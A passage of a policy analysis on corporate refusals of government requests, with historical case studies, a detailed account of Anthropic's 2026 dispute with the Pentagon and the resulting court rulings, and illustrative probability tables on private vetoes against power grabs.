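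The draft is more useful for showing how companies decide. Companies A and B had contacted the NSA within weeks of the attacks to ask "what can we do to help?" The first three companies each agreed without official knowledge of what the others were doing, so none could cite another's refusal as a reason for its own. The chief executives of Companies E and F had both said yes, but concern about the law kept the companies out. Lawyers can refuse on a chief executive's behalf only where the law supports them. It did here, because phone companies faced heavy fines for disclosing customers' records. Yahoo lacked that support a few years later because it was fighting a statute.

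Company E is probably Qwest. *Olympic Fact-Checking of the NSA*, a post on the national security blog emptywheel, presumes so but points out discrepancies between the accounts. In February 2002, Company E's chief executive agreed to supply call records to help secure the Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City. KSL's *NSA was spying on Salt Lake City during Olympics* cites a 2013 Wall Street Journal report that Qwest worked with the FBI and the NSA to collect texts and emails in the area for about six months around the Games. If the identification and the Journal's report are both right, the company behind the best-known corporate refusal of the period had cooperated with a narrower request and declined a broader one.

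Sources also disagree about whether Qwest lost business by refusing. According to ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO* (2007), Nacchio claimed that he turned down an NSA request at a meeting on 27 February 2001, more than six months before the attacks, and that the agency then denied Qwest a large contract called Groundbreaker. He made this claim while appealing a conviction for insider trading, and it supported his appeal because expected government contracts would have explained his optimism about Qwest's earnings. Henson (2007), in *Govt. Account Contradicts Nacchio's NSA Allegations*, reported that newly unsealed court documents refuted the claim. One of them shows that Qwest was among more than a dozen vendors to the group that won Groundbreaker. But Qwest could have been one of those vendors and still have lost a bigger share, and emptywheel's *Update on the Government's Response to Nacchio* found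 it unclear whether Nacchio was right. Sanchez calculates from the leaked draft that the companies that did participate apparently received about $102 million of the programme's $146 million.

Qwest's refusal left a gap in the NSA's database covering many of Qwest's 14 million customers, though AT&T and Verizon carried some calls in the same region. The collection continued everywhere else. Phone records are an unusual product because each company has only its own customers' calls. Companies A, B and C gave the NSA access to 39%, 28% and 14% of international calls into and out of the country, or 81% in all. If A had refused, the NSA would have been left with 42%, and the other two could not have made up the difference. Each phone company that refuses therefore reduces what the government can collect, whereas a government refused by one cloud company can buy the same service from a rival.

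The biggest change came from a provider that had been cooperating all along. After the press exposed the programme in December 2005, it told the NSA that it would prefer to hand over call records under a court order rather than on the president's word alone. The court signed an order on 24 May 2006 that allowed essentially the same collection, but limited who could see the records and required more oversight. In 2008, Congress gave the companies that had helped immunity from their customers' lawsuits, which protected them from the legal risk that had persuaded the others to refuse.

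### One network with no close substitute: Ukraine, 2022

Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, became the Ukrainian army's main means of communication within weeks of Russia's invasion in February 2022. No other network could offer small, fast terminals in such numbers, so Ukraine had only one supplier.

That September, Ukraine sent six small explosive sea drones, guided through Starlink, towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in Crimea. According to Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, the Ukrainians thought Starlink coverage was on near Crimea, but it never had been. When they urgently asked Musk to extend it, he refused. The drones lost their connection and washed ashore. This account corrects Isaacson's 2023 biography, which said Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near the coast during the attack. Musk wrote that agreeing to the request would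 have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war, and told Isaacson he feared Russia would respond with nuclear weapons.

A second incident is more serious if the report of it is correct. Reuters, citing people familiar with the order, reported in July 2025 that in late September 2022 Musk ordered Starlink coverage cut in parts of southern Ukraine, including areas around Kherson, while Ukrainian troops were advancing there. At least a hundred terminals reportedly lost their connection, and a Ukrainian official said an attempt to surround the town of Beryslav failed as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying which parts.

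These are the fastest and most complete refusals of the six cases. One person made the decision, it took effect within hours, and the customer had no alternative provider. Ukraine's sea drones still attacked the fleet at Sevastopol on 29 October, and its army took Beryslav and the city of Kherson in November. The refusals delayed particular operations by weeks, and a delay that long might decide the outcome of a coup.

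SpaceX suffered very little for its refusal. Musk faced angry criticism in Ukraine and the United States, but in June 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract to buy Starlink service for Ukraine. This fits the earlier argument that governments hesitate to punish a company they can't replace.

The case counts against the hope that sole suppliers will protect democracy, because SpaceX refused an elected government defending itself against an invasion, and no court, parliament or board had to approve the decision. Musk gave a second explanation, that American sanctions on Crimea barred SpaceX from providing service there, and said that a request from the US president would have been enough to change the outcome. On that account, SpaceX's veto over Ukraine held only because the US government did not overrule it.

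### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit, 2025

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. According to Amnesty International, the unit's system collected, replayed and analysed millions of calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft had announced in May that a review had found no evidence that its technology was used to harm people in Gaza. On 15 August, Microsoft (2025) said that its standard terms prohibited storing data from mass surveillance of civilians, and it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

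Six weeks later, on 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, including ones for cloud storage and AI services. The review was continuing, but it had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account.

Microsoft learned of the use from the Guardian, whose sources outside the company had information that Microsoft could not reach. Smith thanked the newspaper and wrote that investigators never looked at the ministry's data, because the company promises customers privacy. They read Microsoft's own financial records, emails and internal documents, which showed how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services. As Heim and colleagues' account of cloud companies would predict, Microsoft could tell from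 its bills that the ministry was a large customer, but it needed a leak to learn what the ministry was doing. Employees had protested about the contracts for more than a year, and Microsoft had dismissed several of the protesters. Without the journalists' reporting, the company would probably have gone on supplying the unit.

Smith said that the decision did not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel, and Amnesty International notes that the company still supplies other products to the defence ministry. By closing only some subscriptions, Microsoft avoided the problem of an account used both to pay pensions and to track protesters. It could do this because it could identify the subscriptions that the unit used for storage.

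By then the unit had apparently moved the recordings out of the Netherlands, within days of the first article, according to a Guardian report quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the newspaper's questions. If the sources are right, the 50 days between the article and the shut-off gave the unit plenty of time to copy everything and find another provider. Microsoft could hardly have avoided some delay, because a company that cut off governments on the strength of a newspaper article would often be wrong. It could have frozen the storage while it investigated, but that would have been a drastic step against a customer it had not yet found to be breaking its terms.

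Microsoft seems to have lost little by refusing. It gave up part of one contract, and the Israeli government could not easily punish an American company that supplies so much of what it uses. No public evidence shows that the refusal stopped the surveillance, though it may have made the surveillance slower or more expensive. Every other cloud company also learned from the refusal what the unit was likely to ask of them.

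### The prosecutor's email, 2025

In February 2025, President Trump authorised sanctions against the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The US government named the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, as the first target. American companies that provide services to a sanctioned person risk heavy fines, and their staff risk prison. The court used Microsoft's software for much of its office work.

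The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that Khan had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft answered that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the official under sanctions. The two accounts are compatible, because the court kept its service while one person lost access. It is still disputed who made the decision. Microsoft may have cut Khan off, or the court may have done it after Microsoft explained the alternative, but the difference is small for an institution that depends on one supplier.

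This is the only one of the six cases in which the state wanted the provider to withhold service. The US government made it illegal to serve one man, and a company 8,000 kilometres from The Hague had to respond. The government didn't need to own or break into anything there. A usurper could use the same method against an electoral commission or constitutional court that rents its email and data storage.

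Khan quickly replaced one mailbox, but replacing a whole organisation's software takes much longer. In October 2025, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court planned to move to openDesk, a package developed for the German government. The effect of the lost mailbox on the court's work is hard to isolate, because Khan's bank accounts were also blocked and he went on leave the day after the loss was reported, during an investigation into alleged sexual misconduct, which he denies. The arrest warrant stayed in force.

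Microsoft had a commercial reason to resist the next time, because European governments are large customers and many of them had noticed Khan's case. At the end of April, the company had promised to challenge in court any order to suspend cloud services in Europe. When Washington sanctioned four International Criminal Court judges in June, their accounts kept working, The New York Times reported. This suggests that Microsoft had some freedom in Khan's case too, or that it gained some afterwards.

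### How the cases came to light

The cases roughly fit the earlier arithmetic. The Reichsbank and SpaceX had no close substitute, and their refusals took effect at once. The customers that Qwest, Telenor and Microsoft dealt with got most of what they wanted in other ways. But these six cases are not a random sample. The Reichsbank's cashier is famous because the putsch failed. The Qwest and Unit 8200 cases became news through leaks, and the refusal over Crimea through a biography a year later.

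This kind of publicity can badly distort how often companies seem to refuse. Suppose, with invented figures, that governments make 100 improper requests and companies refuse ten. If half of the refusals but only one in 20 of the cases of compliance are reported, the public hears of five refusals and four or five cases of compliance. Companies then appear to refuse about half the time, when they actually refuse one time in ten. The distortion could also go the other way because, as with internet shutdowns, requests that officials quietly dropped or never made are missing from the record. Six cases therefore can't give a value for r, or for y, the chance that a company yields under pressure.

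These cases also do not include the situation that matters most, in which a head of state controls the police and courts and needs a company's AI to stay in power. Kapp had soldiers but did not control the state, and the phone networks that Myanmar's generals needed could run without the owner's consent. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon is closer because it involves an AI developer and its own government.

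| Case | What the government or usurper wanted | Who refused | Substitute | Cost of refusing | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reichsbank, 1920 | Ten million marks | Bank officers, undersecretaries and the men sent to take the money | None except robbery | None recorded | Small beside the general strike |
| Telenor, 2021–22 | Live interception of calls and messages | The parent company, by selling | A new owner; other networks | Sale at a heavy loss, mostly due to the coup | A delay of some months on one network |
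| Qwest, 2001–04 | Customers' call records without a court order | Qwest, probably after some cooperation | Partial: rivals carried some of the same calls | Disputed loss of contracts | A gap in the database; the programme continued |
| Starlink, 2022 | Coverage for an attack near Crimea | Elon Musk | None at the time | Criticism, then a Pentagon contract | The attack failed; another followed within weeks |
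| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025 | Storage and AI for intercepted calls | Microsoft, after press reports | Reportedly Amazon's cloud | Part of one contract | The data had apparently moved already |
| Microsoft and the International Criminal Court, 2025 | No American services for the prosecutor | Nobody clearly; who ended the prosecutor's access is disputed | Proton Mail for one account; slower for the whole court | Not tested: fines or prison for breaking sanctions | Disruption; the arrest warrant stayed in force |

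## Case report: Anthropic's refusal of Pentagon terms in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose. The government then barred the company from federal work and tried to stop military contractors from dealing with it. The case shows what an AI developer can achieve by refusing when its competitors sell similar products, and what a government can do to it in return. It was a contract dispute with an elected government and is not evidence that a power grab was under way.

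### Two exceptions and a deadline

The US District Court for the Northern District of California described the events in its August ruling, and neither side disputed most of them. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements of the same size that summer. Anthropic's terms for military users already prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system chooses and attacks targets by itself. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top secret work with these limits in force, after 18 months of vetting, and did not treat them as a security risk at the time.

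The limits became a problem in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two limits.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company's restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, a problem that a better model might solve. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes new kinds possible and that existing law was not written with them in mind. "All lawful uses" would therefore permit things that Anthropic thought the law ought to forbid. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

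On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon's many other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Rita Lin, the judge in San Francisco, later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because they treat the company as both essential and a danger to national security.

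Amodei publicly refused on Thursday. At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. He added in the same post that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

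Hegseth did not sign formal designations under the two exclusion statutes until March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. Civilian agencies had not waited for any legal document. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on the Friday evening, and the Treasury, the State Department and several others followed within days. Evidently, a president can get officials to stop using a company's product just by posting about it.

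Anthropic refused new terms but never switched anything off. The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces used Claude in the strikes on Iran that began the day after the president's order. The dispute therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if a developer cut off a government that depended on it.

### Pressure through the cloud companies

Hegseth's post threatened Anthropic most seriously through its suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all hold part of the Pentagon's main cloud contract, and Nvidia also does business with the military. Taken literally, the post would have made each of them choose between the armed forces and Anthropic. Any company that chose the armed forces could not have rented Anthropic machines, sold it chips, resold Claude or, arguably, kept its shares in Anthropic. Anthropic rented almost all of its computing, so without these suppliers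 it could not have kept training or running Claude. The same threat could not have stopped an integrated company such as Google, which has its own chips and data centres.

The law gave Hegseth no such power. The statute he cited lets the Pentagon keep a supplier's products out of sensitive national security systems, but it does not cover a contractor's other business. The formal letter of March 4 was much narrower than the post. Microsoft announced the next day that its lawyers had read the designation and that Claude would remain available to all its customers except the Pentagon. Google and Amazon soon said that Claude would remain available to their customers for work unconnected with defence.

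The cloud companies therefore obeyed the written order and ignored the broader one. They had strong commercial reasons to do so. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft alone, while four companies share a Pentagon cloud contract capped at $9 billion. All three cloud companies also own part of Anthropic. In the earlier arithmetic, ties between layers made a block less likely because the companies would tend to give in together, but here those ties gave the suppliers a reason to support Anthropic.

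Companies with less at stake were more cautious. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin said it would follow the president's direction. One of Anthropic's partners, which had been paying it several million dollars a year, moved a contract with the Food and Drug Administration to a competitor's model, even though the FDA is a civilian agency.

A boycott of this kind works only if nearly all the suppliers obey. Having several interchangeable cloud companies weakens their power to stop a usurper, but it protects a developer that the government wants to isolate. Suppose a developer rents equal shares from its suppliers, and each one defies a boycott independently:

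| Chance that a supplier defies the boycott | One supplier: developer loses everything | Three suppliers: developer loses everything | Three suppliers: developer keeps at least two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 34% | 22% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.8% | 90% |

The last column matters because a developer that loses two thirds of its computing may survive as a company but would struggle to serve its customers. The suppliers would not really decide independently, since the same department would be threatening all of them at once.

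The case does not show what the cloud companies would have done under an order they could not read narrowly. Lin suspended Hegseth's order and the president's ban on March 26, 27 days after Hegseth's post. A president who ignored the courts, or who used sanctions instead of a procurement statute, would have put the suppliers in a much harder position.

The government can also cut off a developer's customers. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June, and that developers in India lost access to them overnight.

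### Replacements within hours, and within months

The Pentagon had a replacement for Anthropic on the evening of the deadline. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted "all lawful uses" for classified systems, and OpenAI announced its own agreement a few hours after Hegseth's post.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told employees the night before that the company shared Anthropic's two limits. In Cason and Mui's experiments, a message like this from the player who stood to gain was the best sign that both players would resist. Altman still accepted the contract, while asking the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer.

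OpenAI maintained that it had kept the limits. Its agreement allowed all lawful purposes, but it described existing law and Pentagon policy as ruling out mass domestic surveillance and requiring human responsibility for the use of force. OpenAI would run its models in the cloud, with its own safeguards and cleared employees involved, which would give it more technical control than Anthropic had over an installed copy. Amodei dismissed these safeguards as "safety theater" in a staff memo that later leaked. After several days of public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added explicit wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted that the company had rushed the announcement.

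Anthropic's refusal may have led to these changes by making it embarrassing for a rival to accept the original terms, so that the Pentagon had to concede something to the next supplier. Or the Pentagon may have accepted OpenAI's wording because it bound the department to very little beyond existing law. The question remains open because OpenAI has published only extracts of the contract.

Google followed in April with an agreement for classified work. In May, the Pentagon announced deals with companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceX to put AI on its classified networks. All five also supply Anthropic with chips or computing power.

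Moving the work took much longer than signing the contracts. Constantin reports that the Pentagon's technology chief said in September, about when the 180 days for removing Claude ended, that roughly 90% of the classified AI work had moved off Anthropic and the rest should follow by the end of the month. Six months is more than twice the 11 weeks between an American election and the inauguration, so someone trying to seize power after an election could not count on changing models before the inauguration.

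Of the four developers that received agreements in summer 2025, one refused the Pentagon's terms and three accepted. That 25% refusal rate is close to the 0.3 in the earlier arithmetic, though four companies are far too few to estimate a rate reliably. The same arithmetic explains why the refusal deprived the Pentagon of little. If four rivals each refuse independently with probability 0.3, all four refuse less than 1% of the time. Google, the integrated company, was one of the three that accepted, so its size did not make it more willing to resist. More companies might refuse to help with a coup than refused a legitimate government's request for lawful uses.

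Officials behaved differently when Anthropic had something the government could not easily buy elsewhere. In April the company announced Mythos, a model it was offering to selected organisations to find and repair software weaknesses. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei and senior White House officials held constructive talks about Mythos on April 17, and journalists reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. At the time, the Pentagon was calling Anthropic an unacceptable risk. Similarly, SpaceX received a Pentagon contract after its refusals in Ukraine, when Starlink had no substitute.

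The government also tried to stop developers from going further than Anthropic had. Constantin reports that a presidential memo in June barred vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces depend on unless the government approves first.

### Support from rivals and their employees

Employees of competing companies objected sooner than their employers did. Before the deadline expired, hundreds of people at Google and dozens at OpenAI, the companies about to receive the contracts, signed an open letter called *We Will Not Be Divided*. It argued that the Pentagon was trying to split the companies by making each afraid that another would give in, and that this would work only while none of them knew where the others stood. This argument matches Weingast's model almost exactly. The signatories asked their leaders to refuse the two uses that Anthropic had refused.

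Employee opposition didn't change the companies' decisions. OpenAI signed within a day or so, and Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior manager who led its robotics hardware work, resigned over the agreement. In April, hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse classified military work, but Google went ahead with it. AI could not yet replace the engineers at these companies, but too few of them were prepared to leave.

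Support in court was broader. Microsoft filed a brief in San Francisco in its own name, asking the judge to suspend the designation. So did 38 employees of OpenAI and Google, acting as private individuals, who argued that the punishment would discourage experts from debating the dangers of AI. In Washington, the appeals court's opinion lists 15 briefs supporting Anthropic and one supporting the government. Anthropic's supporters there included 149 former judges, retired military leaders, Catholic theologians, civil liberties groups and Rozenshtein, whose analysis of the Defense Production Act appears above.

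OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia are not on that list, but their trade associations are. TechNet and three similar groups, whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, filed a joint brief. Companies can object through an association without showing which of them feel strongly, so the government has no obvious target. Hiding who had resisted also helped in Cason and Mui's experiments.

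The briefs defended Anthropic's right to refuse without punishment, but they did not commit anyone else to refusing. They could make refusal less risky for a company, but they did nothing to stop the Pentagon from buying from a competitor, and some of the companies behind the trade groups' brief signed Pentagon deals within a month. The briefs did help Anthropic somewhat. Lin cited both the employees' and the trade groups' briefs as evidence that the government's actions would frighten others into silence.

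### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue twice, because only the appeals court in Washington may review exclusions under the broader statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713. It filed both cases on March 9. Judge Lin, in San Francisco, suspended the government's measures on March 26. The Washington court refused to do so in an order of April 8, signed by Judges Henderson, Katsas and Rao, which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a fairly contained financial loss to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

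The final rulings came a month apart, and disagreed:

| Question | San Francisco, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the statute cover? | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
| Does Anthropic fit? | No | Yes, whatever its motives |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
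| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it should have had one first | Yes, a hearing afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation, president's ban and contractor boycott all unlawful | Exclusion remains |

Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. The evidence included the two social media posts attacking the company's "arrogance" and ideology, and a four-page memorandum in which Michael repeatedly mentioned its statements to the press. The Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years, and Michael was still negotiating on friendly terms the day the designation arrived. The government's lawyers also wrote that Anthropic might secretly alter its model regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin took this as an admission that the company would have been punished even if it had accepted the terms. Anthropic lost one main claim, that the president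 had exceeded his own powers. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon is free to buy its AI from any company it chooses.

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion for himself and Judge Neomi Rao. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by one of the trade groups that had supported Anthropic, explains that much of the decision depended on two verbs in the statute. The statute covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to "deny" its use. The majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow it. Under these definitions, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is a supply chain risk, even if it does so openly and for good reasons.

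Anthropic had argued that it could not interfere with a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The majority replied that every new version reflects Anthropic's choices, and that the department cannot keep using an old one forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of a model shutting down and causing a military operation to fail. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority also held that Hegseth's failure to give advance notice did no harm. Anthropic contested the designation afterwards and Hegseth rejected its arguments on June 3, so an earlier hearing would not have helped.

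Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach". In her dissent, she argued that "manipulate" should mean something hostile and deceptive because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" in the statute, and that it therefore should not cover a contractor that honestly enforces its own published terms. She added that, under the majority's reading, the company that replaces Anthropic would have to agree to whatever the secretary demanded or risk the same label.

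The rulings are compatible on the statutes, since the Washington majority said it did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower law. They conflict over why the government acted, and some evidence supports each court. On February 24, before Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth threatened the designation and said Anthropic could avoid it by accepting the contract term, which supports the majority. But a disagreement over a Pentagon contract does not explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, or why a military contractor could not sell Anthropic office furniture. The breadth of the punishment is better evidence for Lin's view.

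The Washington ruling matters more to a company considering a refusal. Under it, openly declining a contract term can be enough to exclude a company from Pentagon work, even if the company has good intentions and a long public record. The government also paid little attention to its defeat in San Francisco. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*, Michael posted in early September that the label still applied to Anthropic throughout the department and the defence industry. This was largely correct, because the other designation had never been suspended.

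On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full appeals court. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even with no sign of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, before the court had ruled on the petition, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant a rehearing. Morse counts three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Even a quick rehearing would come more than nine months after the designation. The emergency order in San Francisco, which took 17 days, is the only part of this litigation that moved fast enough to matter in a coup.

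### What the refusal cost

Anthropic's direct loss was small. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of the $14 billion in annualized revenue that Anthropic reported in February 2026.

The indirect losses could have been far larger. Anthropic told the court in San Francisco that more than 100 business customers had contacted it about their fears over the designation, and that investors had raised similar concerns. It expected the full set of measures, if they stood, to cost it between 50% and 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected with the Pentagon, and to reduce its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. Anthropic made these forecasts when it needed to prove it was suffering harm. The court's account of actual losses is much shorter, and its clearest example is the partner that switched models for its Food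 and Drug Administration contract. Reuters reports that Anthropic says the designation has already cost it billions, but without a breakdown.

Anthropic gained more elsewhere than it lost. The day after the president's order, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. In April, Anthropic reported annualized revenue of more than $30 billion, over twice the February figure. Most of this growth probably came from demand for its coding tools and would have happened without the dispute. But the publicity attracted some customers, a benefit unavailable to a company that refuses in secret, as Yahoo had to.

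The costs may rise now that the Washington court has ruled. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether. The ruling does not require this, but if many contractors do it out of caution, Hegseth's boycott will partly happen anyway.

Anthropic could afford to refuse because most of its customers were private and its suppliers kept working with it. Palantir, a data company that supplies software to the Pentagon and ran Claude on some of its classified systems, earns about half its revenue from governments. The same threat would have put most of such a company's business at risk by the end of the week.

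## The argument over private vetoes, and ways to make a refusal hold

When Hegseth announced the boycott of Anthropic, he accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", according to The Daily Wire's *Pentagon Moves To Blacklist AI Company In Escalating National Security Clash*. The charge needs an answer even if the boycott was wrong. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can stop funding a war, but neither can dismiss the head of a private company. A company that decides which lawful things an elected government may do therefore holds public power without being accountable to the public.

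### The case against a company's veto

*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes this argument for the America First Policy Institute, the think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a company letting the armed forces come to depend on its product while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". In Thayer's view, a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical system is a danger in wartime even if it never intends sabotage.

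In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, Rozenshtein (2026) opposes the Pentagon's threats but shares part of this view, arguing that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the air force a fighter jet and then choose its missions. Rozenshtein also imagines a different president in 2029 and an xAI that refuses to let its models help process asylum claims or enforce civil rights. Many of Anthropic's supporters would then side with the government. Musk's refusal to extend Starlink coverage for a Ukrainian attack is a real example of such a refusal by a private company.

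Administration officials also raised a practical objection, telling Axios (*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026) that the military can't argue with a supplier about individual uses, before or after an operation. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi worries more broadly that Anthropic concentrates on the dangers of centralised power and neglects those of a state too weak to act or to steer events. If every important supplier can refuse, a government may fail to do things its citizens need.

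### Buying elsewhere, and checks outside the state

The usual reply is that declining to sell is not a veto. Rozenshtein argues that Anthropic may keep its limits and the Pentagon may find another vendor, but neither may compel the other. Experts quoted by the University of Oxford (2026) likewise pointed out that the Pentagon could have ended the contract or reopened the bidding.

But this reply works only when the government can buy from another company, and in that case the refusal probably stops nothing. Rozenshtein concedes that if Anthropic holds firm, "the government will simply get unconstrained AI from someone else". A sole supplier's refusal can stop a usurper, but that company really does have the veto that Hegseth complained about, because the government can't buy elsewhere.

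A sole supplier therefore needs a different defence, that some checks must lie outside the state in case a usurper runs it. Thayer's argument assumes that officials answer to the people. A president who ignores a lost election no longer does, and the inspectors, prosecutors and generals who might object all report to that president. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points to South Korea in 2024, where several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. Those commanders were unelected, just as company executives are. If AI systems take over such jobs, the people still able to refuse may be those who supply the AI.

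This defence is narrower than it looks, because a commander who refuses to arrest legislators is refusing an unlawful order, while Anthropic wanted to rule out some uses that were, or might be, lawful. The more a company limits its refusals to plainly illegal orders, the better the comparison fits, but it will then not refuse a usurper who changes the law first.

### How many legitimate orders would companies block?

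Even well-meaning companies will sometimes refuse the wrong orders. Suppose the government gives 100 contested orders and one of them is a real power grab. A provider refuses a real grab 80% of the time and a legitimate order 5% of the time, and providers decide independently. (These figures are invented, and 80% is far more optimistic than the 30% used earlier, so the last column shows the result at 30%.)

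| Whose refusal stops an order | Chance of stopping the real grab | Legitimate orders stopped, out of 99 | Chance of stopping the grab if each refuses only 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only provider | 80% | 5 | 30% |
| Any one of three | 99% | 14 | 66% |
| Any two of three | 90% | 0.7 | 22% |
| All three | 51% | 0.01 | 3% |

Three sole suppliers almost never let the power grab through, but about 14 of every 15 orders they stop are legitimate. Moving from one sole supplier to three raises the chance of stopping the grab by 19 percentage points and blocks about nine more legitimate orders. The change is worthwhile only if a successful power grab is at least 48 times as bad as blocking a legitimate order. Most people would say it is far worse, at least if the blocked order is for a database search rather than a missile defence system.

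The trade-off depends heavily on how rare power grabs are. If one contested order in 10,000 is a real grab, the 48 becomes about 4,800. If a mature democracy gave its suppliers a broad licence to refuse orders, most of the orders they refused each year would be legitimate, and the democracy would probably revoke the licence before it was needed.

Requiring two refusals out of three looks best in the middle columns, where it stops the power grab nine times in ten and wrongly blocks less than one order. At the lower refusal rate, it does worse than a single provider because two companies seldom both refuse. Requiring agreement keeps eccentric companies from obstructing the government, but it stops a usurper only if most companies can be relied on to refuse.

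### A veto written into the contract

Davidson and colleagues favour contracts that let the company and the government each veto a dangerous project. These contracts rely on the government being unable to change a supplier's terms by itself. They also address part of Thayer's complaint, because officials know about the limit and accept it before they depend on the product.

The Pentagon found a way round that protection within a year. It didn't rewrite Anthropic's terms but demanded new ones and punished the company for declining. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, describes further weaknesses:

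- In an ordinary federal contract, a company that objects must usually keep working and seek a remedy later, and the remedy is usually money.
- Many AI deals seem to be "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main procurement rules. The company then has only the rights it negotiated.
- Ending the contract comes too late to prevent the misuse that prompted it, and the government may not allow it. The Washington Post reported that officials would have used government powers to keep Claude running until they had a replacement.

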